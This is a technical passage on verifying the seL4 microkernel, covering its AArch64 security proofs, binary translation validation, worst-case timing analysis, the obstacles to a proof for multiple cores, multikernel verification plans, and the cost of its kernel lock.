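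Floating-point registers raise the same problem. Barry (2026), who worked on these proofs at Proofcraft, reports that the two objects "required novel proof techniques", but his abstract doesn't describe those techniques. A workable proof presumably has to track whose values the registers hold and whether the running thread can access them. The timer fault that Barry found during the integrity proof also arose because the kernel leaves a VCPU loaded.

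Proofcraft has not published how much effort the AArch64 proofs took, so only their dates can be compared with those for RISC-V. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021), the team announced the integrity proof for RISC-V in July 2021 and the confidentiality proof that December. On both architectures, integrity came about 13 months after functional correctness. Confidentiality took another five months on RISC-V and almost 16 on AArch64, where it arrived on 21 August 2026. In its roadmap, the seL4 Foundation had expected it by the end of June.

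The new register problem probably explains part of the difference, but staffing and funding may also explain some of it. The NCSC funded functional correctness on AArch64 and later the security proofs. In 2022, Proofcraft still listed the AArch64 ports of the security, binary and initialisation proofs as needing funding.

### System initialisation

The security theorems apply only to a correctly configured system. As seL4 explains, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads. If the first user program mistakenly gave the driver a capability to the flight control's memory, the kernel would correctly let the driver use it.

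The initialisation proof addresses this risk. A developer describes the intended objects and capabilities in capDL, a language for modelling systems in terms of their capabilities. A general-purpose initialiser, an ordinary user program, reads the description and makes the kernel calls to create everything in it. The proof shows that the resulting system conforms to the description. It doesn't cover the kernel's start-up code, which runs earlier.

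The initialiser depends on kernel calls doing what the capDL model predicts, so the proof repository also contains a refinement proof between capDL and the abstract specification (listed in seL4's *L4.verified*). A port has to extend the capDL model to the new architecture's objects, such as AArch64's VCPUs and page tables, and then repair both this refinement proof and the initialiser proof.

So far only 32-bit Arm has the complete result, for the Sabre Lite board. Proofcraft's August 2026 status diagram marks the work on AArch64 as started, although the Foundation's March 2026 roadmap didn't list it. RISC-V has had both security proofs since 2021 but still has no initialisation proof, so developers have to check by other means that a system's starting capabilities match its policy.

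### Binary verification

The C proof may not describe the running kernel if the compiler has a bug or interprets an ambiguous part of C differently from the Isabelle model. To address this, the team tried CompCert, a verified compiler. *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) gives two reasons against using it. CompCert produces slower code than the standard compiler, GCC, and its proof doesn't connect to the seL4 proofs because it uses a different logic and a different model of C.

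The team instead lets GCC compile the kernel and then checks the result, a method called translation validation. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, describe the original version for 32-bit Arm. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A tool takes the Isabelle model of the C code, the same one that the refinement proof uses, and translates it into a simple graph language. Each node in a graph assigns a value, chooses a branch or calls a function.
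2. A decompiler in HOL4, another proof assistant, turns the machine code into mathematical functions. It uses a formal model of the processor's instructions and proves that each function describes the code accurately. These functions are then exported to the same graph language.
3. A third tool pairs each C function with its compiled version. It asks SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a formula, whether the two versions can ever behave differently.

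Suppose a C function takes a 32-bit unsigned number *x* and returns (*x* + 1) × 2. GCC might compile this as a shift to the left by one bit, which doubles *x*, followed by the addition of 2. The tool asks the solver for an *x* with

*(x + 1) × 2 ≠ (x ≪ 1) + 2, calculating modulo 2³²*

No such *x* exists, so the two versions match. If the compiler had added 1 by mistake, the solver could find *x* = 0, for which the C function returns 2 and the machine code returns 1.

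The real comparison also includes memory, the stack and the registers that a function must leave unchanged. When one function calls another, the tool assumes that the called pair matches and checks that pair separately. It unrolls loops that run a small, fixed number of times. For other loops, it looks for a relation between the variables in the two versions and proves by induction that the relation holds in every iteration. This search doesn't have to be trusted, because a wrong guess fails the later check.

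The binary proof depends on functional correctness because a C compiler may assume that a program never overflows a signed integer or dereferences a null pointer. The translated C code marks each such violation as an error, and the binary verification tool assumes that no run reaches one. The existing proofs about the C code justify this assumption. Because both proofs use the same Isabelle model, they also no longer depend on whether the tool that translates C into Isabelle interprets the C standard correctly.

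The 2013 result covered about 9,500 lines of C and 11,736 machine instructions, compiled with GCC 4.5.1 at optimisation level 1. It left out the assembly routines and the special memory accesses that control hardware. The kernel normally used level 2, and level 1 made system calls 15–20% slower. At level 2, Sewell and colleagues could handle most loop-free functions, but not the whole kernel.

Extending the binary proof to a new architecture requires a formal model of its instructions, a decompiler for them, and rules for how functions pass arguments and results. The move to 64-bit RISC-V also made the proof harder for the solvers to check, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the word size. Matt Brecknell, Zoltan Kocsis and colleagues solved this problem in 2021, and *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* describes RISC-V as the first 64-bit architecture with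 a binary proof of this kind.

In a comment under that announcement, Heiser wrote that doing the same for AArch64 "wouldn't be too bad" but would be of little use without functional correctness. AArch64 has had a functional correctness proof since April 2024, but nobody has announced a binary proof for it.

One reason may be the condition of the tools. Binary verification has few handwritten proofs to repair after a kernel change, because the solvers can run again, but the tools must keep up with both the kernel and the compiler. In September 2025, Spinale said the first aim of his maintenance work was to restore the checking tool's "former glory" by accounting for changes in seL4 and GCC. The two dates in the table therefore don't guarantee that the newest kernel passes when compiled with a recent GCC.

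Spinale's longer-term aims include supporting AArch64 and optimisation level 2, and making the tool easier to maintain and audit and able to handle larger programs. With funding from the seL4 Foundation, he is rewriting the checking tool. In September 2025 the part that checks a proposed match was complete, but the part that searches for one was not. The new tool's documentation, *seL4 binary verification*, explains how developers can compare it with the old one, down to the exact scripts that each sends to the solvers, to guard against the new tool accidentally checking something weaker.

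### Execution time

MCS sets the minimum budget at twice the WCET, so the WCET must be a true upper limit. It has to come from analysing the machine code, because measurements can miss the slowest case.

Trustworthy Systems' *WCET* describes the usual method for finding the kernel's worst-case execution time. A tool extracts every path through the kernel from the binary and adds up the time for each, using the maximum time of every instruction and a model of the caches. Someone must also supply an upper limit for each loop whose number of iterations isn't fixed. A solver then finds the slowest path.

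The longest path a timing analysis tool finds may be impossible. Suppose an operation spends 400 cycles on a step for threads and 300 on a step for page tables. Unless the tool rules out an object being both, it reports 700 cycles, while the true maximum is 400. Excluding such paths usually requires information about the program that compilation has removed.

*Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) presented the first analysis of this kind for seL4, on the ARM11, a 32-bit Arm processor. The safe limit was about four times the longest time the team observed. Much of this gap came from the processor's cache, which could store an item in any of four places, selected at random, so the team could safely count on only a quarter of the cache's capacity.

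The team first worked out loop limits and impossible paths by hand. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) replaced these manual steps with proof in *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS*. They proved the facts about the C code, where the kernel's invariants are available, and used binary verification to transfer them to the machine code. The method found limits for all the loops and ruled out many, possibly all, of the impossible paths.

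By then the analysis was already becoming unusable. Arm had introduced processors that execute instructions out of order and had stopped publishing instruction timings, even for its simpler in-order designs. The analysis tool, Chronos, no longer had a maintainer, and the kernel kept changing. Heiser told the seL4 Devel mailing list (2021) that the tools had "bitrotted". seL4 had lost its timing guarantee, although no functional correctness proof had failed.

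Sillitoe and colleagues are now rebuilding the timing analysis for the MCS kernel on 64-bit RISC-V, using an open-source tool called Heptane. Heptane was designed for application programs, which finish by returning from their main function and mostly access the stack and global variables. But a kernel finishes by switching the processor to user mode, and it follows pointers to arbitrary addresses. Heptane also lacked some of the RISC-V instructions that only kernels use.

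The kernel's size caused another problem. It has about 3,200 basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch). The analysis treats a block separately for each chain of calls that can lead to it, which produces 1.5 million cases. Heptane originally processed these in an inefficient order and kept recalculating earlier results, so it never finished. After the team changed the order, the cache analysis took about an hour and the solver took another two.

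Sillitoe, a recent graduate with no experience of timing analysis or formal methods, needed five to six months of full-time work to reach this point. That is much less than the person-years a refinement proof takes, but he has not yet produced a usable limit on execution time. The tool assumes that every instruction that doesn't access memory takes 3 cycles, a full cache miss takes 100 cycles, and every loop runs at most 10 times.

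With these placeholders, the longest system call takes 21 million cycles, the longest interrupt 470,000, and a message on the fast path 19,000. At 1 GHz, 21 million cycles would take 21 milliseconds, so every thread would need a budget of at least twice that, or 42 milliseconds. That is more than four times the 10-millisecond period of the network driver in the earlier MCS example. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the team had "re-established" the analysis, but the re-established method does not yet provide guaranteed time bounds.

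Some loops will be hard to bound even with the proofs about the C code, because the number of iterations depends on how a system is configured, for example on how many scheduling contexts are waiting in a queue. The team must either express the WCET in terms of such numbers or make more kernel operations interruptible, which would require proof repairs.

The team gets its instruction timings from CVA6, a RISC-V processor whose design is public. Engineers run random tests on a simulation of each execution unit and record the longest delay. They then try to prove that no delay can be longer, using a model checker, which examines all possible behaviours of the design. If it finds a counterexample, they raise the limit or correct their assumptions about the unit's inputs. Sillitoe and colleagues expect to finish this work in the first quarter of 2027.

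Those timings will apply to CVA6 but not to other RISC-V processors, which may take a different number of cycles for the same instructions. A WCET result therefore has to be redone for each processor design, even within one architecture. Arm has since resumed publishing timings for its in-order processors, and the team plans to analyse a suitable 64-bit one.

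## Why does the proof not cover a kernel running on several cores?

Every proof described so far assumes that seL4 runs on a single processor core. An unverified version runs on several cores, but Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the verification still applied only to single-core configurations. The restriction has lasted because the refinement theorem's definition of one kernel step depends on the single-core assumption.

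### One entry, one step

On one core, a system call, fault or interrupt starts the kernel, and no program runs until the kernel finishes. The kernel keeps interrupts switched off while it runs, but some long operations check at fixed points whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel records the remaining work and exits before it takes the interrupt, as von Tessin explained in *Towards High-Assurance Multiprocessor Virtualisation* (2010). The C code therefore behaves like an ordinary sequential program.

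This lets the proofs treat each kernel entry as one indivisible, or "atomic", step, an assumption that Lewis (2024) spells out in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*. The specifications describe an operation as a function from a state σ to a set of possible outcomes, each with a return value *r* and a new state:

*operation(σ) = {(r₁, σ₁), (r₂, σ₂), …}*

The intermediate states do not appear because nothing else can observe or change them, so the code may briefly break an invariant during an operation.

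Suppose instead that two cores run the kernel at once and share one set of scheduler queues without a lock. The relevant invariant is that a bit in the scheduler's bitmap is set exactly when its queue contains a thread. Thread T, with priority 200, is the only thread that can run.

1. Core 0 starts to choose its next thread. The invariant holds.
2. Core 0 reads the bitmap and finds the bit for priority 200 set.
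3. Core 1 handles a call to suspend T. It removes T from the queue but has not yet cleared the bit, so the invariant is now false.
4. Core 0 takes the first thread from the queue for priority 200. The queue is empty, so it gets a null pointer.
5. Core 1 clears the bit, and the invariant holds again.

On one core, both functions are correct. The one that suspends T restores the invariant before it finishes, and the one that chooses a thread never breaks it. But in the proof about choosing a thread, the invariant holds at step 4 because it held at step 1 and nothing in that function changes the queues. This reasoning does not cover changes made by another core. Clearing the bit before removing T would not help, since core 0 had already read the bit.

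### SMP seL4 and its lock

In the symmetric multiprocessing (SMP) version of seL4, one kernel instance serves all the cores. McLeod (2022) shows in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels* that each core has its own scheduler queues, a pointer to its current thread, and a record of whose floating-point and virtual-processor registers it has loaded. The cores share the other kernel objects, such as thread control blocks, endpoints and capability tables.

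A single big kernel lock lets only one core at a time run the main kernel code. In Linux, such a lock would slow the system even with a moderate number of cores. In *For a microkernel, a big lock is fine*, Peters, Danis and colleagues (2015) argue that the lock suits a microkernel whose cores share a cache, because system calls are so short that cores seldom wait for one another.

The lock is a queue known as a CLH lock, which Colvin, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe in *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures*. Each core has a small record called a node, marked either "pending" or "granted", and there is one spare node.

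1. A core that wants the lock marks its own node as pending.
2. In one indivisible operation, it puts its node at the end of the queue and learns which node was there before.
3. It waits until that earlier node says "granted", and then enters the kernel.
4. When it leaves, it marks its own node as granted, which admits the next core. It keeps the earlier node for its next turn.

The lock prevents the failure in the scheduler example, because core 1 must finish suspending T before core 0 can look at the queues. Even with the lock, the sequential proof does not automatically apply as if the cores were simply taking turns. McLeod judges that the lock simplifies verification, "but not by a lot initially".

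### Stopping another core

One difficulty is that, with several cores, the kernel's data describes threads that are currently running on other cores. On a single core, when one thread deletes another, the other thread is not running. Von Tessin found in *The Clustered Multikernel* (2012) that with several cores it may be running, even with a lock.

Suppose thread A runs on core 0 and thread B on core 1. B is executing its own program, so it does not need the kernel lock. A enters the kernel, takes the lock and deletes B. Core 1's current-thread pointer now refers to a deleted object, while B keeps running. When B next enters the kernel, the kernel uses that pointer and corrupts whatever now occupies that memory.

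Core 0 must therefore stop core 1 before deleting B. It sends core 1 an inter-processor interrupt, a signal from one core to another, and waits for a response. But core 1 may be waiting for the lock, which core 0 holds. To avoid a deadlock, core 1 has to respond while it waits, so the code that responds runs without holding the lock. The code that enters the kernel also runs without it, since a core has to execute some instructions before it can try to take the lock.

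A defect on x86 shows the risk in this code. According to the release notes for seL4 16.0.0, one core could stall another just as a thread on the second core was entering the kernel lock. The kernel then corrupted that thread's restart program counter, the address from which it would later continue, so the thread could resume at the wrong instruction. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a fault because it depends on two cores acting at almost the same moment. The single-core proof could not have found it either, because with one core there is no second core to cause the stall.

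Other defects came from data that the lock does protect. Until version 13.0.0, the MCS kernel wrongly assumed that clocks on different cores agreed when it used their time readings (seL4, 2024). A lock ensures that only one core reads a value at a time, but it does not synchronise the cores' clocks. The same release fixed a case in which the multicore kernel continued to use a scheduling context after freeing its memory.

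### Caches, programs and reordered memory

Each core also has its own cache of address translations. When the kernel unmaps a page, it changes the page table and removes the old translation from the cache of the core it is running on. The other cores may still hold copies, so the kernel must signal them to remove those copies and must wait until they have done so.

In November 2018, Stefan Kalkowski of Genode Labs, a company that builds an operating system framework, reported that seL4 on x86-64 sometimes left unmapped memory accessible from other cores. His test started a thread on every core and had each one read some shared memory. After the main thread unmapped and destroyed that memory, the threads on the other cores could still access it. If the kernel had already reused the memory for a page table, an ordinary program might have been able to rewrite the table. The developers later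 merged a fix.

Even on one core, the existing proof assumes that the kernel handles this cache correctly. A multicore proof could make the same assumption, but it would then also have to cover the signals between cores and the waiting. Otherwise, the team would have to model the caches.

User programs cause a separate problem, because they do not take the lock and can run on one core while the kernel runs on another. Suppose the kernel reads a message length from memory that a program can write, checks that the length is within the limit, and then reads it again to copy the message. Both reads give the same value on one core, but with two cores another thread of the program can change the length after the check. Lewis therefore lists a new proof obligation, to show that the kernel does not depend on anything a user program can access. He leaves interference between two user programs to whoever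 verifies the whole system.

Finally, a processor may carry out memory accesses in a different order from the one in the program. McLeod gives a standard example in which two variables, *A* and *B*, both start at 0:

| Core 0 | Core 1 |
|---|---|
| write 1 to *A* | write 1 to *B* |
| read *B* | read *A* |

If the cores took turns, at least one of them would read 1, because whichever read comes last follows both writes. On real hardware, both can read 0, because a core may hold its write in a private buffer and do its later read before the write reaches memory.

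A correct lock protects the data it guards from such effects, but the lock itself consists of memory accesses that the processor can reorder. Colvin and colleagues found that an Arm processor may swap the first two steps of the CLH lock. A core's node then joins the queue while still marked "granted" from an earlier turn. The next core reads this mark and enters, so two cores are in the kernel at once.

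Colvin and colleagues first used Isabelle/HOL to prove the lock correct for instructions that run in program order. They then worked out which reorderings on Arm would matter. The lock needs one constraint to keep two of its steps in order. It also needs memory barriers after a core acquires the lock and before it releases it, so that the kernel's own memory accesses happen while the core holds the lock. They derived these requirements from a simplified version of seL4's code and do not report that the kernel fails to meet them.

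The proof of the lock covers only the lock itself. It applies to code from which the interrupt handling had been removed, so it would not have exposed the defect fixed in version 16.0.0. It also does not show that the kernel accesses shared data only while holding the lock, which has to be proved for every program that uses a lock. It shows that a waiting core never moves backwards in the queue, but not that the core eventually gets its turn.

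### Lifting the sequential proof

Von Tessin, then a doctoral student at NICTA and the University of New South Wales, made the earliest attempt at a multicore proof for seL4. He tried to keep the sequential proof and derive a multicore theorem from it. His design, which he called a clustered multikernel, divides the cores into groups. The cores in a group share one kernel with a big lock, and the groups share no kernel data with each other.

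Within a group, he split the kernel state into a local part *l* for each core and a shared part *s*. When core 1 enters the kernel, it combines *l₁* with *s*, performs an ordinary single-core step, and separates the result again:

*(l₁, s) → (l₁′, s′), while l₂ stays the same*

He proved a general theorem about such systems. If the single-core implementation refines its specification, several copies of it that take turns refine several copies of the specification. The theorem requires every invariant to split into a statement *L* about the local part and a statement *S* about the shared part.

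When core 1 takes a step, the single-core proof guarantees that *S(s′)* holds afterwards. Core 1 cannot change *l₂*, so *L(l₂)* still holds. Together, these make up core 2's whole invariant, so no new proof is needed. But the statement "*l₂* points to a valid thread control block in *s*" does not split this way, because it relates *l₂* to *s*. Core 1 can make it false by changing *s* alone.

seL4 has a handful of invariants like this, all of them about the current thread. Von Tessin discovered the thread-deletion problem while trying to prove them by hand. He fixed it with only 80 lines of C, but the fix needed two new thread states and eight new points at which the kernel can interrupt an operation. One new invariant took 1,000 lines of proof.

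Start-up needed more proof than this fix did, at 6,400 lines. The first core writes configuration data to memory and then starts the others, which read it. Von Tessin modelled processors on which the start signal could take effect before the write, so he had to prove that a memory barrier always comes between the write and the signal.

He estimated the entire proof at about 12,000 lines, compared with 200,000 for the original verification. The original took 11 person-years, so at the same rate 12,000 lines would take one person about eight months. The estimate includes two refinement proofs he had not done, one for the start-up code and one for the fix to thread deletion. He also worked with the x86 version, whose C code had no proof at the time.

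A larger weakness is that his theorem assumes the lock surrounds the entire kernel transition. In SMP seL4, the entry code runs outside the lock, and a core answers signals while waiting for it. The theorem would therefore be most useful for the code under the lock, and the rest would need a way to reason about cores that interfere with each other.

### Reasoning about interference

The oldest general method for proving concurrent programs correct is named after Susan Owicki and David Gries. Engineers attach an assertion to every point in each program and prove, as they would for a sequential program, that each step leads from one assertion to the next. They then show that no step of any other program can make those assertions false. If one program has *m* assertions and the other has *k* steps, this takes up to *m × k* extra checks. Lewis puts the kernel at about 10,000 lines of C, so with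 one assertion and one step per line, two cores running the same code would require up to 100 million checks.

Trustworthy Systems used this method on eChronos, a much smaller real-time operating system that runs on one core but allows interrupts while its own code is running. According to the group's *Multicore seL4 Verification*, it modelled how the system's code and interrupt handlers interleave, and proved the main correctness property in Isabelle/HOL. The proof was about the model and had not yet been connected to the C code. To make that connection possible, the group developed Complx, which adds parallel execution to the language that the seL4 proofs use for C code in Isabelle.

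Rely-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones developed in the 1980s, avoids checking every pair. Each core has a guarantee *G*, which limits what its steps may do, and a rely *R*, which limits what it expects from other cores. For data *x* protected by a lock, where *x′* is the value after a step, the two conditions for a core are:

- *R:* if this core holds the lock, then *x′ = x* in every step by another core.
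- *G:* if another core holds the lock, then *x′ = x* in every step by this core.

Engineers check each of the *m* assertions against the rely *R* and each of the *k* steps against the guarantee *G*. They then show once that every core's guarantee satisfies the other cores' relies. The number of checks grows with *m + k* instead of *m × k*. Colvin and colleagues used this method for the CLH lock.

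The existing specifications cannot represent steps by another core, because an operation returns only its outcomes. Klein (2018), in *A Concurrency Model for seL4*, proposed replacing these specifications with a "trace monad", in which each outcome also includes a trace of observable steps. A label on each step shows whether the operation itself or its environment performed it.

To preserve the old proofs, Klein puts interference only at marked points, for instance just before the kernel reads memory that it shares with user programs. Code between these points behaves as it does on one core, so its proof text could stay the same. He estimated that the team could probably reuse most of the sequential proofs.

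By 2024, Proofcraft had a proof-of-concept framework that combined these ideas. It uses the trace monad for the specifications, and Complx with rely-guarantee reasoning for the C code. Connecting the two requires an extra kind of refinement, because the specification may change a queue in one step where the C code needs five, and another core could act between those steps. The proof has to show that the five steps still have the same effect as the one. Lewis's list of unfinished work included the rules for the trace monad, this extra refinement, and the tools that translate the Haskell and C code into Isabelle.

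Even with a complete framework, the team would still have to apply it to more than 500 C functions. Lewis points out that verifying SMP seL4 requires full concurrency reasoning from the start and gives no assurance until the whole proof is finished.

The trace monad has since been put to a different use, verifying user programs. *Mechanising Local Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad* (Zhao, 2026) adds rules from separation logic, which let engineers prove something about one component without mentioning memory it does not touch. The rules are intended for programs built with Microkit, a framework for seL4 systems with a fixed set of components. In Zhao's example, one component sends integers no greater than 10, another forwards those that are not negative, and a third records them. She proves facts about each component separately and combines them to show that every recorded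 number lies between 0 and 10. The rules may be useful for the kernel later, but the paper assumes seL4 is already verified and does not extend its proof to several cores.

### A concurrent kernel that does have a proof

In 2012, von Tessin knew of no finished refinement proof for a multiprocessor kernel. The Verisoft XT project had verified large parts of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines on several processors. But the project had proved properties of individual functions and data types, and he judged that these did not establish functional correctness for the whole system.

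CertiKOS is a kernel from Yale University. In 2016, its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove functional correctness for a multicore version with separate locks for different data structures. This showed that a concurrent kernel can be verified. In March 2020, a user on the seL4 mailing list asked why the same could not be done for seL4.

Gernot Heiser (2020) replied that CertiKOS was a "toy system" with almost no useful functionality and about a tenth of seL4's speed. He added that its multicore version requires a lock for every data access, even a read, which would be unacceptable for seL4. Heiser helped design seL4, so this is a competitor's opinion, and his remarks about speed and functionality do not show that the method itself is unsuitable.

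The difference in design is a better explanation. CertiKOS has a simpler interface and mostly keeps the data of different cores apart. Its proof requires a core to have exclusive permission for data before using it. A lock can provide this permission, but so can dividing memory so that each core has its own part. In SMP seL4, a single call can affect objects anywhere in the system. If a program revokes a capability, for example, the kernel follows the derivation tree to every copy, including those held by programs on other cores.

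To use the CertiKOS method, the seL4 team would have to show that the kernel has permission for each of these accesses, or change the kernel so that fewer of them cross from one core's data to another's. The team would also have to translate the argument into Isabelle and connect it to more than a million lines of existing proof. It could not reuse the CertiKOS proof itself, which covers different code and a different specification. CertiKOS relies on separation, and in that respect it is more like a multikernel, in which every core runs its own copy of the kernel, than like SMP seL4.

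## Can running a separate kernel on each core make multicore seL4 verifiable?

In a multikernel, each core runs its own copy of the single-core kernel in its own part of memory, so the copies have no common data to protect with a lock. David Cock of Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4, called this design "the agreed path to multicore seL4" in a 2025 seL4 Summit abstract. The proof is unfinished, and the design restricts how programs can use several cores.

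### Two kernels and a shared region

McLeod gives an example in which a client program on core 0 uses an adder program on core 1. The developer divides the memory before the system starts:

| Physical addresses | Used by |
|---|---|
| 1,024–1,280 MB | kernel 0 and its programs |
| 1,280–1,536 MB | kernel 1 and its programs |
| 1,536–1,792 MB | programs on both cores |

The design is called a static multikernel because this division stays fixed while the system runs. Each kernel can still create and delete programs within its own 256 MB.

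Both kernels treat the shared region as device memory. seL4 lets programs map device memory into their address spaces but never creates its own objects there, so no page table or thread control block can end up in memory that programs on the other core can change.

The client and the adder communicate as follows:

1. The client writes its request to the shared region and uses a capability to signal core 1.
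2. Kernel 0 sends core 1 an inter-processor interrupt.
3. Kernel 1 handles it like an interrupt from a device and signals the notification object that the adder is waiting on.
4. The adder acknowledges the interrupt and reads the request. It returns the answer in the same way.

The two kernels never read or write each other's data. Lewis expects the kernel's interface to stay almost the same. Most of McLeod's changes were to the loader, the build tools and a framework for user programs.

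### Why most of the proof could be reused

The sequential proof treats each kernel call as one indivisible step, which is wrong for two cores that change the same data. If their data is separate, the assumption can be justified. Suppose kernel 0 carries out a call in steps *a₁* and *a₂* while kernel 1 carries out another in steps *b₁* and *b₂*, and the steps happen in this order:

*a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂*

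Steps *b₁* and *a₂* use different memory, so swapping them does not change the result:

*a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂*

Now kernel 0 finishes its call before kernel 1 starts, and the sequential proof covers each call. The same argument works for longer calls and more cores. It fails for SMP seL4, where *b₁* might remove a thread from the queue that *a₂* reads.

Reordered memory accesses also cause fewer problems, because a core's own writes always appear to that core in program order and no other core reads its kernel's data. But the kernels still share some hardware, and programs on different cores share memory, so the proof needs additional arguments for both.

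### What remains to be proved

The team must show that the kernels' memory never overlaps. Von Tessin proved a theorem of this kind in 2012 for the abstract specification of his clustered multikernel. He showed that start-up divides the memory for kernel data among the kernels, and that no kernel later creates data outside its share. Proving the second claim took only a few dozen lines because it was a special case of an invariant from the original proof.

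Most of the work of proving von Tessin's theorem concerned start-up, which the existing seL4 proofs don't cover. He had to write a 1,300-line specification for it. In a multikernel, the separate start-ups must also be compatible. If a configuration error gave both kernels the memory block at 1,280 MB, each could start correctly by itself, but one would later overwrite the other's page tables.

In 2024, Lewis marked the sequential proof of the interface for signalling between cores as done, although the repository's proof updates for the Arm capability date from July 2025. The proof covers the kernel that sends the signal, but the team still has to connect it to the interrupt that arrives on another core.

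The interrupt controller is a further difficulty because all the kernels use it. For example, a kernel that resets the controller during start-up could switch off interrupts another kernel has already enabled. According to a participant in *Unikernel vs SMP vs Multi-Kernel docs?*, a thread on the seL4 forum, sharing this hardware currently works "mostly by chance".

As on SMP seL4, programs on other cores can change shared user memory while the kernel is running. The specification must allow for this, and the proof must show that the kernel does not depend on the contents of that memory. The device-memory rule also helps here, because seL4 does not allow a thread's message buffer to be in device memory, so another core cannot alter a message while the kernel is copying it.

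Lewis's roadmap divides the work into seven steps:

1. Verify the code changes, mainly the signalling interface, with the existing sequential methods.
2. List the properties that the multikernel needs, such as separate resources.
3. Prove these properties for one kernel at a time, still sequentially.
4. Give the specifications parameters, such as the location of a kernel's memory, so that they can describe several kernels.
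5. Combine the kernels in one model where they take turns and each call is still indivisible.
6. Complete the framework for reasoning about concurrency.
7. Prove functional correctness for kernels that really run at the same time.

Step 4 builds on Klein's work on new boards, which replaced fixed memory addresses in the proofs with named constants. But a constant has only one value in each build, and a theorem about two kernels needs two base addresses at once.

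Unlike a proof of SMP seL4, a multikernel proof could benefit users before its last step, because the third step already gives evidence that the kernels stay separate. The forum participant argues that the current proof "still mostly applies" to a multikernel, because a second kernel is much like a device that accesses memory on its own. This is reasonable, but the existing theorem assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved. Until the separation proof is finished, users have to trust that this assumption holds for every other core.

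### What the theorem would cover

Nobody has published the exact statement of the final theorem. The roadmap suggests something like this:

*If the kernels start correctly in memory regions that do not overlap, then everything the C code of each kernel does is allowed by the abstract specification for its region, whatever happens on the other cores.*

The theorem would not show that programs on different cores work together correctly. In McLeod's example, the adder might read the request before the client has finished writing it. The theorem would also keep the hardware assumptions of the single-core proof, and would have to assume that the interrupt controller delivers signals to the right core.

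The security proofs would need further work. The confidentiality proof relies on a scheduler that runs one domain at a time, but domains on different cores can run simultaneously. McLeod lists a unified domain scheduler for all cores among the later steps. Timing leaks through caches shared between cores would be a separate problem, since the existing confidentiality proof does not cover them either.

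### Progress at Proofcraft and Kry10

Cyberagentur, Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, is funding the current work. Cyberagentur (2025) reported signing contracts for five projects in January of that year. One went to Kry10, a New Zealand company that sells an operating system built on seL4, with Proofcraft as its subcontractor.

The project, known as Dyvercon, runs from August 2024 to August 2028, according to Cyberagentur's programme page *Ecosystem Formally Verifiable IT* (2023, updated April 2026). It aims to produce a reference platform for multicore systems that developers can update while the systems are running. The platform is to include a development kit, a supported hardware configuration and a demonstration system.

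In April 2026, at a Cyberagentur milestone summit, Gerwin Klein presented Proofcraft's work on extending the proofs to the static multikernel. Proofcraft reported the presentation but did not say which steps of the roadmap were complete. A month earlier, Heiser had described the multikernel verification as "in progress". By 30 October 2026, the seL4 Foundation had not announced a finished multikernel proof on its news page.

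The project has until August 2028, but its published aims do not include a date for the functional correctness theorem. Cyberagentur calls the whole programme "highly ambitious and risky" and expects the basic research to take five to ten years, including a follow-up project.

Some developers already use multikernels without official support. They build a single-core kernel several times, each with a different memory description, or modify the start-up code and write their own loader. According to the forum thread, programs can signal other cores through the kernel on Arm and through firmware on RISC-V. x86 doesn't support this signalling, and the participant knew of nobody working on it.

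### How much does the lock cost?

In 2015, Peters and colleagues argued that one lock is enough for a microkernel on a few cores that share a cache. *An Evaluation of Coarse-Grained Locking for Multicore Microkernels* (Elphinstone, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2016) tested the claim in more detail. Three of the five researchers on the 2016 paper had also worked on the earlier one.

Elphinstone and colleagues compared three versions of seL4. The first used the big kernel lock. The second used finer locks, and sending a message normally required four of them: a general lock that many cores can hold at once, one for each of the two threads, and one for the endpoint. The third used hardware transactions on x86, where the processor runs kernel code without taking a lock and undoes the work if another core interferes.

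The table shows the basic overhead, measured as the extra time two threads on one core take to send messages to each other compared with a kernel that has no locks. No other core was competing during the test.

| Version | x86 server processor | 32-bit Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Big kernel lock | about 3% | 23% |
| Fine-grained locks | 20% | over 70% |
| Hardware transactions | 17% | not tested |

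The overhead was higher on Arm mainly because of memory barriers. The big lock needed 6 barriers for this test and the finer locks needed 16, and each barrier took 6 to 19 cycles.

With more cores, time spent waiting for the lock matters too. Suppose each core runs its own program for *a* cycles between kernel calls and then holds the lock for *s* cycles. One core occupies the lock for a fraction *s* / (*a* + *s*) of the time, so the lock is fully occupied at about

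*(a + s) / s cores.*

Elphinstone and colleagues estimated *s* at 358 cycles on the x86 machine. With 4,000 cycles between calls, the limit is about 12 cores, and with 500 it is between 2 and 3. Their queueing model, which also allows for calls that arrive at random, predicts that 14 cores with 4,000 cycles between calls have the throughput of about 11 cores that never wait. They judged this good enough to use all 14 cores of one processor. Adding a second processor made the lock slower, because passing it between processors took longer.

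They also ran Redis, a data store, as an extreme case with only 800 to 1,600 cycles between calls. The big lock matched the best version until five cores, after which throughput fell. On the four-core Arm board, the lock scaled perfectly even with 500 cycles between calls.

Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reached a less favourable conclusion about the lock in an abstract for seL4's 2026 summit. He reports that it can add around 50% overhead to critical seL4 operations, and that a multikernel scales better while keeping system calls as fast as on one core. The abstract does not name the processor, the operations or the number of cores, so the 50% is not directly comparable with the earlier 3% and 23%.

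The two results are compatible, because a lock can cause little waiting and still slow down every call. The effect on a program depends on how often it calls the kernel. Suppose the lock lengthens a call from 400 to 600 cycles. A program that runs for 4,000 cycles between calls then takes about 5% longer, but one that runs for only 400 cycles between calls takes 25% longer.

A multikernel also has drawbacks that a test of individual system calls does not show. Elphinstone and colleagues pointed out that cores that share a cache can exchange data in tens of cycles, less than a system call takes. They therefore preferred a clustered multikernel like von Tessin's, but the lock within each group of cores leaves much of the verification problem that the static multikernel avoids.

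### Fixed partitions and moving threads

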